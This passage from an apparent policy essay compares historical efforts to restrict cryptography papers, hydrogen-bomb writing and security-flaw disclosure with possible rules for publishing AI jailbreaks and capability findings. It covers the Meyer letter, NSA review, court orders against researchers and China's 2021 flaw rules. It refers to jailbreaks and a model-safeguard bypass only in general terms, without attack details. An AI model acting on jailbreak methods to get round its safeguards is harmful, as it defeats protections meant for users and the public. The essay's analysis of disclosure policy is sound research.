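None of these rules was written for chatbots, and most would not cover a paper that reports a model's score on a virology test or a new jailbreak.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on AI and computer security on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration cut off access to Fable 5. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director then uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted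 partners.

The classification applies to the government's own tests and threshold. The order doesn't mention findings by outside researchers, so a university group that measures a model's hacking skills with its own tasks can publish the score. The order also disclaims any authority to require a licence for developing, publishing or releasing AI models, but this disclaimer doesn't cover papers about them.

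One section directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. This could increase the risk of prosecution for a researcher who lets an AI agent attack someone else's system without permission, but the offence would be the break-in, not the paper.

Outsiders know little about how the rest works. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order does not define a covered frontier model and that the scheme will have gaps if major developers stay out. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that officials announced in August that they had met their deadline for the voluntary framework, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it. In June, Hickok's *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI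 Executive Order* (2026) had criticised the order for its lack of openness.

The agencies may share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A researcher who doesn't receive them cannot find out whether a model she is testing has crossed the government's threshold, or therefore whether officials would consider her result sensitive. Academic cryptographers had the same problem in the 1970s.

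### The Meyer letter

Until the mid-1970s the American government had almost all the country's expertise in cryptography. In 1976 Martin Hellman, a professor at Stanford, and his student Whitfield Diffie published the principles of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange coded messages without first agreeing on a secret key. The technique now protects most commerce on the internet. Diffie and Hellman had used no classified material, but according to an internal NSA history, the agency regarded their technique as classified anyway.

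In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's papers and was organising a symposium at Cornell University that October. He warned that publishing work on codes could break arms export laws, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA.

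The agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that a Senate committee concluded Meyer had acted on his own initiative, and the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes his warning as unofficial. Still, the letter's recipients had to decide what to do before anyone had established this.

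Hellman wrote a memo to Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, asking for advice. He accepted that secrecy about codes had been extremely useful in the Second World War. But he argued that companies and private citizens now needed codes too, because they were starting to keep so much information on computers, and that weak commercial codes were themselves a danger to national security. He also wrote that he had once asked the NSA which subjects to avoid, but its staff would not tell him.

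Schwartz found nothing in the rules on classified information that prevented the group from publishing unclassified work. A prosecutor could try to treat a talk as an arms export, but it was unclear whether such a case would survive a First Amendment challenge. In Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), Hellman recalls Schwartz warning him that, if a court found him guilty, "we can't go to jail for you".

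The symposium went ahead on 10 October without incident. The only concession was that Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig did not present their own papers, as they normally would have. Schwartz had advised against it because they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would harm a young researcher more than a tenured professor. After talking to their families, they stood on the stage while Hellman spoke for them.

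The letter had no legal force and didn't stop any paper from being published, but it frightened the people with the least protection. A doctoral student who found a jailbreak today would be in a similar position to Merkle and Pohlig. A hobbyist would have even less protection, with no professor to give the talk or university lawyer to consult.

### Two secrecy orders

The secrecy orders did have legal force. In October 1977 a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent Office wrote to Davida that he could go to prison for two years and pay a $10,000 fine if he disclosed its principles to anyone except federal agents. The letter gave no reason or end date for the secrecy and mentioned no way to appeal.

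A group of engineers in Seattle received a similar order. They had developed an inexpensive voice scrambler, which keeps eavesdroppers from understanding a conversation, and planned to sell it. They complied at first and asked permission even to discuss the patent with Olwell, who was trying to help them. The Patent Office told them that the Army was responsible. Olwell later learned from government files that the Army's reviewer had advised against secrecy and that the order had come from the NSA, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

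When the Seattle group's appeals through official channels failed, they took their story to a journalist at *Science*, which published it in September 1978. The government lifted their order in October. It had already lifted Davida's in June, after protests and wide press coverage.

Both orders came from people who had examined the inventions and had clear legal power to keep them secret, but neither order lasted more than a few months after becoming public. These two inventors may be unusual, because an inventor who quietly obeys an order leaves little trace. The NSA's 260 orders suggest that most recipients obeyed, and the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell how many other inventors the prospect of an order had deterred.

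### Control through grants

Inman first wanted a law on cryptography modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The NSA's history describes his bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control over academic life. Diffie and Landau, in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy*, call the attempt to make codes born secret "a dramatic failure". Diffie was one of the researchers the agency had wanted to restrain, but the NSA's own history supports his view that the attempt failed.

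The agency had more influence over research money. From 1977 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of America's basic research, let the agency comment on grant proposals about cryptography. The NSF kept the final decision and refused to accept objections without reasons.

In the summer of 1980 Inman wrote to the foundation about proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest, two of the three inventors of the RSA code, which secures most encrypted traffic on the internet. The NSA had concluded that publishing their likely results would seriously damage national security, and suggested that the two men apply to the agency for funding instead. Adleman protested because he feared that his work would be classified.

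The foundation funded both researchers, but Adleman's grant required him to report any results that might need to be secret and wait up to 60 days for a review before publishing them. Rivest's university, MIT, thought this wording broke its own policy. It also thought the wording was unnecessary, because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT negotiated wording it could accept, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

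This was a legal duty to delay publication, though for much less time than Carlini's 90 days for a repair, and it bound only researchers who accepted the funding. It also came too late to cover RSA, the most important result. The NSA had read and approved the earlier proposal that funded Rivest's work on RSA, because the wording was so general that its reviewers did not see what the work might lead to. Anyone who screens proposals for AI research would face the same difficulty, since a project to test a chatbot's safeguards may find nothing or find a universal jailbreak.

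### Two hundred papers for the NSA

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group to look for a compromise. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer. They decided against making authors submit every paper on codes to the agency, because without security clearances they could not judge how much secrecy the country needed, and because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme.

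Under the plan they proposed, an author would send a paper to the NSA and to a journal at the same time. The agency would reply promptly with any changes, cuts or delays it wanted, and would explain its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Even after that, the author could publish the paper unchanged.

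Davida was the only member of the study group to vote against the voluntary review scheme. He thought reviewers would struggle to separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to codes in use. He also feared that the scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed.

| | By 1982 | By 1984 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | About 46 | About 200 |
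| Papers the NSA objected to | 2 | 9 |
| What happened to those papers | Settled to everyone's satisfaction | 6 changed, 3 withdrawn |

The three withdrawn papers, 1.5% of the submissions, are the clearest examples in this history of academics giving up publication at a government's request. The count excludes any researchers who never submitted their papers, and those with the most sensitive results had the most reason not to.

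The NSA was not fully satisfied either. It worried that a "blockbuster" paper, reporting a radical breakthrough, might reach a journal's reviewers and spread before the agency had read it. That danger would be greater for an AI finding, because arXiv may publish a preprint the evening it is submitted, whereas a journal in 1982 took months to print a paper, which gave the agency time. A similar scheme for jailbreaks would work only if authors waited for the reply before posting anything.

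The review continued for about a decade. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because codes had found so many new uses. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Stanford Magazine that a voluntary system like this is "really the best anyone has been able to come up with".

Inman and Hellman both later revised their views, in ways that don't fully support either side. Inman said that the researchers' codes had spread much more slowly than he had expected, because there was little demand for them outside governments, and that they had harmed American intelligence less than he had feared. If he had to decide again, he would be more interested in how quickly the codes could protect American companies. Hellman would still have published most of what he did, but he regretted how he had made the decision. He said that he had listened to his ego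 and looked for reasons afterwards, and that the result "could have been something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, was preparing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used declassified and public information. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which makes no exception for information worked out from open sources. It obtained a preliminary injunction, a temporary order blocking publication until the court could decide the case.

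Then a newspaper published similar information, and the court's order was lifted. No final ruling settled whether Congress can make a private citizen's thoughts about nuclear weapons secret as soon as they occur. Supporters of compulsory control can point out that an American court granted a prior restraint on what may be the most dangerous subject. Opponents can reply that the order bound one magazine and could not stop other people who had read the same public documents from publishing.

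The case was about journalism, but its ending is relevant to academic research too. A court can order an author not to publish only if it knows who the author is and what they are about to publish. The doctoral student might tell the developer about her jailbreak 90 days before publishing it, which would give the government time to go to court. Pliny the Liberator announces his jailbreaks within hours of a model's release, so they would already be public before a court could act. An injunction therefore works best against researchers who give warning, who are also the most likely to leave out the dangerous part.

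The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) examined invention secrecy, cryptography and atomic restricted data together. In all three, officials were claiming control over ideas that had never belonged to the government.

### A hundred papers in one meeting

The largest single suppression of papers took place in 1982, when the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified technical papers from a meeting of optical engineers. The Office of Technology Assessment lists the episode among a series of disputes over export controls. During these disputes, officials also asked universities about their foreign students and put clauses in research contracts that required review before publication.

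These controls achieved far more than Meyer's letter had. Many defence researchers depend on the department for contracts and clearances and cannot easily ignore its wishes. The controls also caused a long quarrel with the universities, which led the National Academy of Sciences to appoint a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell. The panel concluded that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little to the loss. It thought that a general policy of secrecy would eventually weaken American technology, and recommended contract clauses for the few borderline subjects that could not be completely open. NSDD-189 followed in 1985.

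The government tried once more to control information that was neither secret nor its own. In October 1986 it adopted a policy on "unclassified, but sensitive" information, which it defined broadly enough to include economic, agricultural and industrial data. At about the same time, FBI, CIA and NSA officials visited commercial database companies and asked about ways to control who subscribed. Librarians, scientific societies and the database industry objected, and the government withdrew the policy in March 1987. Hugging Face would be in a similar position today if officials asked it to check who downloads certain files, though it already has the means to check.

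### From papers to products

After its bill failed, the American government largely stopped trying to control what researchers wrote about codes and concentrated on the products that used them. Until the 1990s it treated most encryption as a munition, and a company needed an individual licence to export it. In 1992 officials agreed to faster approval for products with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for an ordinary personal computer to break in about a month.

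According to Diffie and Landau, the export rule also weakened the codes that Americans used at home. Typical American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad and found it expensive to build two versions of a product. Selling a stronger version to Americans would also have shown foreign customers that they were getting the worse one. Most companies therefore sold everyone the weaker version. Diffie and Landau estimate that the policy kept strong encryption from spreading for forty of its fifty years.

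US export controls on encryption broke down in the 1990s. Internet commerce created a demand for strong encryption, and foreign competitors were willing to supply it. Programmers also began to share the source code of whole operating systems, so someone in another country could add the missing encryption. In 1996 the National Academies recommended looser controls. Of the 16 experts on their panel, 13 had security clearances, so they probably knew the risks. The government gave in on 14 January 2000, when new rules allowed the export of retail products with encryption of any strength.

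Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, also challenged the export rules in court. He wanted to publish the code of a new encryption method online without a licence, and argued that the rules violated his freedom of speech. He won in a district court and then in an appeals court. A larger panel of appeals judges was due to hear the case again, but the government changed its rules first and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

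In that dispute the government did not contest that the First Amendment protects source code printed on paper, and it claimed control only over code in electronic form. A researcher who describes a jailbreak in a paper might also post a script to run it, which would be electronic code. Because Bernstein's case was left unfinished, it is uncertain how much protection the script would have.

Controlling access to AI models resembles the second stage of this history. A handful of companies serve the leading closed models, and the government has already used export law against one of them. Open-weight models now play the role that shared source code played in the 1990s.

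### How AI research compares

Wallerstein warned in 1982 that the voluntary review of cryptography papers might not work in other fields, because cryptography was unusual. It had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA understood the papers as well as their authors did, and it found few that caused problems.

| Feature | Cryptography around 1980 | Hydrogen bomb design in 1979 | AI capability findings |
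|---|---|---|---|
| Groups able to do the work | A few dozen researchers | Very few could build a bomb, but more could describe one | Universities, firms and hobbyists in many countries |
| Dependence on public money | Considerable, through federal grants | None for writing an article | Low for most tests of existing models |
| Need for rare materials | None | Nuclear material, but only to build the bomb | None for a jailbreak |
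| A reviewer whom researchers trust | The NSA, for those who chose to submit | None; the government's experts were on the other side in court | No single body |

The most obvious difference is the number of people involved. Promptfoo's database alone gained 259 papers on attacks in the first hundred days of 2026, more than cryptographers published in two years. Small numbers also made it easier for cryptographers to agree, because most were colleagues who could talk before deciding whether to publish. Pseudonymous hobbyists on different continents have much weaker ties.

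The government had its best opportunity to delay publication when it funded the research, and dual-use review in biology still depends largely on public funding. A person testing a chatbot may not need a grant or access to pathogens. They mainly depend on others for access to closed models, and the companies that control those models are not bound by the First Amendment as the government is.

The need for rare materials or equipment also limits the harm that published findings can do. Someone who read about the hydrogen bomb in 1979 still had no plutonium, and someone who gets good advice on viruses from a chatbot still needs a laboratory. Hacking has no such barrier. A government that wanted to restrict a few AI findings would therefore have a stronger argument for restricting those about computer attacks, but the argument would be weaker in another respect, because defenders need the same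 findings to repair their systems.

Of the four features, a government could most easily supply the trusted reviewer. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart already test leading models, so they have much of the expertise a reviewer would need, as the NSA did. The cryptographers' experience suggests that researchers would need to know in advance which findings the reviewer wanted to see. The NSA refused to tell Hellman this, and a classified threshold would conceal it again. Researchers would also need an answer within days and a way to appeal to people the reviewer had not chosen. Even then, the scheme would mostly attract researchers who had already decided to be careful.

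## What have court orders and reporting laws done to security researchers?

A private company can also ask a court to stop a researcher from publishing, even without a secrecy law. Claimants have used copyright, hacking law, breach of confidence and contract against people who found flaws in transport cards, car keys and iPhones. China went further in 2021 by regulating what anyone in the country may publish about software flaws. Security research is the closest comparison to AI capability findings because in both fields a person with a computer can produce a dangerous result without anyone's permission.

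| Case | Legal ground | What the court did | How long the order held | Was the material already out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXP v. Radboud University, Netherlands, 2008 | Mainly copyright | Refused to stop a paper | No order | In part, through other researchers |
| Boston's transit authority v. three MIT students, United States, 2008 | Anti-hacking law | Banned disclosure | Ten days | Yes, on slides given to a conference audience |
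| Volkswagen v. Garcia, England, 2013 | Breach of confidence | Stopped a paper | The paper appeared two years later | The paper was not, but software containing the secret was on sale |
| Magnet Forensics v. Paradigm Shift, United States, 2026 | Trade secrets and contract | Ordered the removal of an article and code | Provisional, with no trial yet when the judge made it | Yes, for five weeks |

### Transport cards and car keys

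The Dutch chipmaker NXP sold the Mifare Classic, a chip used in contactless cards for public transport and building access. Researchers at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked out its secret cipher and found that they could copy cards. They warned the Dutch government and NXP in March 2008 and planned to present a paper in October. NXP asked a court in Arnhem to stop them. In July the court refused, holding that freedom of expression protected the paper and that any damage to NXP came from selling a weak chip. The paper appeared on schedule, seven months after the warning.

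That August, three MIT students were due to speak at DEF CON, a hackers' conference in Las Vegas, about weaknesses in the fare cards of Boston's transit authority. The authority sued them and MIT under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The day before the talk, a judge forbade the students to disclose anything that would materially help someone get around the fare system, and they cancelled. But the conference had already handed out their slides, and the authority had included a confidential report by the students in its public court filings. Ten days later a second judge let the order lapse because he thought the Act probably applied to sending harmful code to a computer, not to giving a talk.

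Flavio Garcia, who co-wrote the Mifare paper, fared worse in England. By 2013 he had moved to the University of Birmingham. He and two colleagues at Radboud had analysed the cipher in a chip that prevents a car from starting without its key. They told the chip's maker what they had found roughly nine months before they were due to present the work. Volkswagen, which used the chip, asked the High Court in London for an order against publication.

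The researchers had extracted the cipher from a program sold online for reprogramming car keys, and had turned down Volkswagen's request to leave the sensitive details out of their paper. The judge thought that the program's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly and that the researchers should have realised this. He recognised the value of academic work but thought the paper would help car thieves, so he blocked publication until a trial. After long negotiations, the researchers published the paper in August 2015 with one sentence removed.

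Both European courts weighed freedom of expression against a company's interests, and the source of the researchers' information helps explain why the results differed. The Mifare team had worked from the chip itself, while Garcia's team had relied on a program of doubtful origin. A student who finds a jailbreak by questioning a chatbot is in the same position as the Mifare team. If she started from a leaked description of the company's filters, she would be much closer to the position of Garcia's team.

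The authors and Volkswagen eventually settled by removing a single sentence from the paper. This also suggests that editing the paper was a better remedy than banning it. An independent expert who could identify that sentence in 2013 might have prevented most of the two-year delay.

### Magnet Forensics and Paradigm Shift

On 18 June 2026 the Spanish security firm Paradigm Shift published an article about a flaw in the chips of several older iPhones and working code to exploit it. The flaw is in code that Apple permanently wrote into the chips when it made them, so no software update can repair phones already sold. Paradigm Shift said it had reported the flaw to Apple first and coordinated the disclosure, according to MacRumors' *Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Facing New Unpatchable Exploit* (2026).

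Magnet Forensics, not Apple, brought the lawsuit. The Canadian firm sells tools for getting into locked phones and says it was already using the flaw for its customers, who include police forces. It says it has more than 6,000 customers in 100 countries, according to NDTV Profit's *IPhone Hacking Firm Sues Ex-Worker Over Alleged Theft Of Secrets*. Paradigm Shift sells to the same kind of buyer.

On 7 July, Magnet sued Paradigm Shift and an engineer named Mario Del Gaudio in federal court in Atlanta. Del Gaudio had worked on Magnet's secret method as a contractor from November 2023 to November 2024 and later became connected with Paradigm Shift. In its complaint, quoted in 9to5Mac's *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade* (2026), Magnet calls the published exploit "in substance" the same capability. Magnet also said Paradigm Shift had ignored several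 letters demanding the exploit's removal. Paradigm Shift maintains that the research was its own.

iPhoneAddict.fr's *Faille usbliter8 et jailbreak iPhone* ("The usbliter8 flaw and iPhone jailbreaking") reports that Magnet also demanded punitive damages, Paradigm Shift's profits from the information, and the removal of material that others had derived from it and posted elsewhere.

After a hearing on 16 July, Judge Victoria Calvert found that Magnet was likely to win its trade secret and contract claims. On 21 July she ordered Paradigm Shift and Del Gaudio to take down the article, the code and related material by the end of 23 July. The post was gone by the following day, when MacRumors published *Lawsuit Filed After Apple's A12 and A13 Chips Hit With New Unpatchable* (2026). Paradigm Shift, a foreign firm, had therefore complied with an American order five weeks after publishing the post.

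Calvert refused Magnet's request to search the defendants' computers and accounts immediately, leaving this to the normal exchange of evidence. She also observed that Del Gaudio might have copied no files and only remembered how the method worked, according to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces ‘unpatchable’ iPhone hack offline*. This matters to anyone who changes employers in this field, because researchers cannot leave their knowledge behind, and the judge granted the order even though Del Gaudio might have taken nothing else.

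Magnet told the court that publication had made the method less valuable by alerting Apple, which might now fix the flaw. But an update cannot repair the affected phones, so Magnet's larger loss was probably exclusivity, since anyone with the code could now try for free what Magnet had been selling. Removing the code may have protected some phone owners from less skilled attackers, but the phones remained vulnerable, and people who had already saved the code still had it. The order mainly protected a business that had profited from the flaw while Apple and the phones' owners did not know about it.

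*Policy Pulse* points out that existing protections for researchers did not help because they deal with anti-hacking laws, not trade secrets or contracts. Stealing trade secrets can also be a crime. NDTV Profit reports that a court sentenced a former contractor for the defence company L3Harris to more than seven years in prison for stealing hacking tools and selling them to a Russian broker. He sold the tools secretly rather than publishing them, so his case is a poor guide to what a researcher would face.

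Another American court gave much more weight to whether the material was already public. In October 2013 Battelle Energy Alliance, which runs the Idaho National Laboratory, asked a court to order the firm Southfork Security to disable its website and remove information about software that Battelle said infringed its rights. *Court Orders Imaging to Ensure Preservation of Self-Proclaimed Hacker's ESI*, a summary of the case, reports that the judge agreed without first hearing from Southfork, partly because its people called themselves hackers. When he learned that the source code was already public, he refused a longer order and lifted part of the first one, though the court kept copies of the hard drives. A secret is normally hard to protect once it has been published, so the order against Paradigm Shift is more surprising.

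### China's rules on software flaws

Three Chinese government bodies jointly issued rules on security flaws in July 2021, which took effect that September. The rules cover software and hardware makers, network operators, and any organisation or individual in China that looks for, collects or publishes flaws. A maker that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the industry ministry within two days.

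Researchers do not have the same two-day duty. The rules encourage them to tell the maker, but restrict what they can do next:

- They may not publish a flaw before the maker offers a fix, unless they have consulted the maker and the authorities have assessed the case.
- They may not release tools made specifically for exploiting flaws, or exaggerate a danger.
- They may not give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation or individual except the product's maker.
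- During major national events, they need permission from the police ministry to publish.

The first restriction removes the deadline that coordinated disclosure depends on. A slow maker can keep a researcher waiting indefinitely unless the authorities step in. Mindgard could publish when Moonshot did not answer its emails, but a researcher in Beijing who found a software flaw might not be able to publish if the maker did not reply.

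### Alibaba Cloud and Log4Shell

The first prominent test came within three months. On 24 November 2021, an engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported the Log4Shell flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the affected program, Log4j. The flaw became public around 9 December. Later that month, Chinese media reported that the industry ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information about threats, because the company had not promptly told the ministry about the flaw.

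The engineer had done what coordinated disclosure requires. The rules also place the two-day duty on a product's maker, and Alibaba had not made Log4j. The ministry evidently expected more from a large security team than the rules plainly required. Six months outside a partnership was a mild penalty, but it showed every other Chinese company that reporting to a foreign maker was not enough.

The rules' effect on the number of flaws that Chinese researchers report abroad is harder to establish. The obvious measure is how often companies such as Apple and Microsoft credit them in security notices, but a fall in credits after September 2021 could be due to either of two earlier changes. Chinese teams had largely stopped entering foreign hacking contests in 2018, and in 2020 the United States put trade restrictions on Qihoo 360, whose staff had found many flaws in Western products. Researchers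 could also have still been reporting flaws but asking companies to leave out their names.

Some evidence suggests that the reports reach Chinese state hackers instead. In its 2022 report on digital threats, Microsoft said that these hackers were using more previously unknown flaws, and that this probably reflected the first full year of the new rules. This is a reasonable inference, because a ministry that hears about every flaw within two days has a supply of unrepaired ones. But Microsoft could count only detected attacks, and it inferred the cause from the timing.

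A control meant to keep flaws from attackers can therefore give those flaws to one powerful attacker. An AI rule could have the same effect if it required researchers to send working jailbreaks to a government whose intelligence services could use them.

### Why companies obey, and who need not

China's leading security researchers mostly work in the laboratories of large technology companies. Those companies need licences, government customers and official goodwill, so a ministry can discipline many researchers by pressuring a few employers. Chinese online services must also check their users' identities, which makes it risky for an individual to post a flaw on them. The Alibaba case is good evidence that a state can control researchers through their employers, but much weaker evidence that it can control hobbyists who have no employer.

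The rules also apply only to activity in China. They did not cover Mindgard in Britain, and they cannot prevent an American from publishing a flaw in a Chinese product. A researcher in China who hides their identity well can still post abroad, and one such post is enough to make a flaw public. Most professionals have good reason not to try, because they would give up credit and probably a bounty, and would risk punishment if the police traced the post.

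Since 11 September 2026, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting it, submit an assessment within 72 hours, and file a final report after a fix. *Policy Pulse* noted in late July that the EU's cybersecurity agency had still not opened the platform for these reports. The European deadline is shorter than China's, but the reporting duty covers only flaws that attackers are already exploiting and does not govern when researchers may publish.

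Germany may move closer to the Chinese arrangement. A draft reform described in an August issue of *Policy Pulse* would order the national cybersecurity agency to pass previously unknown flaws to the foreign intelligence service. Researchers who now trust the agency might then hesitate to report flaws to it. Latvia, by contrast, is considering a law that would expressly permit researchers to probe the systems of certain regulated organisations.

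### What each tool could do to an AI finding

A court order depends on someone having a legal right in the information. People who might be harmed by a biological weapon have no such right in the text of a jailbreak, however dangerous it is. The likely claimants are AI developers, testing firms and their clients.

| Tool | Who could use it | Whom it could stop | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret claim | A developer or testing firm whose secret the finding reveals | Former staff, contractors and testers with inside access | Independent discovery is lawful |
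| Contract claim | Whoever made the agreement | Bounty participants, evaluators and perhaps ordinary account holders | Outsiders have signed nothing |
| Breach of confidence | The owner of confidential information | Researchers who knew, or should have known, that a source was improper | It does not cover a researcher's own discovery |
| Anti-hacking law | The operator of the system | People who enter it without permission | The second Boston judge doubted that it covers a talk |
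| Copyright | The owner of the code or text | People who copy a filter's code or a model's hidden instructions | It does not protect the idea behind a method |
| Reporting and publication rules | A government | Developers and identifiable researchers in its territory | Foreign and anonymous authors |

Bounty participants are the most exposed to lawsuits because they have signed confidentiality agreements. A lawsuit over a published jailbreak would resemble Magnet's. Non-profit evaluators that test unreleased models under contract are in a similar position. A developer that objected to a report could sue, and a small non-profit might remove a result because it could not afford to fight the case.

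The doctoral student's position is much better. American trade-secret law allows people to use what they discover independently or work out from a product they obtained lawfully. She has agreed to the chatbot's terms of service, and the company could argue that her jailbreak broke them. But a court would have to decide whether any breach justified stopping a paper, and closing her account would be quicker and cheaper than suing. Her university could also be a defendant, as MIT and the European universities were, and might either defend her or press her to settle.

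Pseudonymous hobbyists are the hardest to sue. A court could order an American platform to identify an account or remove a post, but copies would stay online elsewhere.

Magnet's case suggests that courts applying these laws might help to keep an AI safeguard broken. Suppose a firm sells jailbreaks to government clients without disclosing them to the AI companies. An employee who resigned and publicly reported one could face the same claims as Del Gaudio, even if the report led the developer to fix the flaw.

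Lawsuits are also slow for material that readers can copy in seconds. Magnet waited two weeks from filing to get its order, despite asking for urgent treatment. Anthropic's filter against the Fable 5 bypass took about as long, but it worked even against people who had already seen the method. A company that runs a model on its own servers is therefore usually better off fixing the model than suing.

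Copies of an open-weight model cannot be repaired this way, so a Chinese-style publication rule would work differently for them. It is unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw under the 2021 rules. If a country wrote a similar rule for AI that barred publication until a fix existed, a researcher who broke the safeguards of a downloaded model might never be allowed to publish. The rule would need an exception that lets the researcher say that the safeguards fail, because governments and companies that rely on the model could not otherwise learn this from the researcher.
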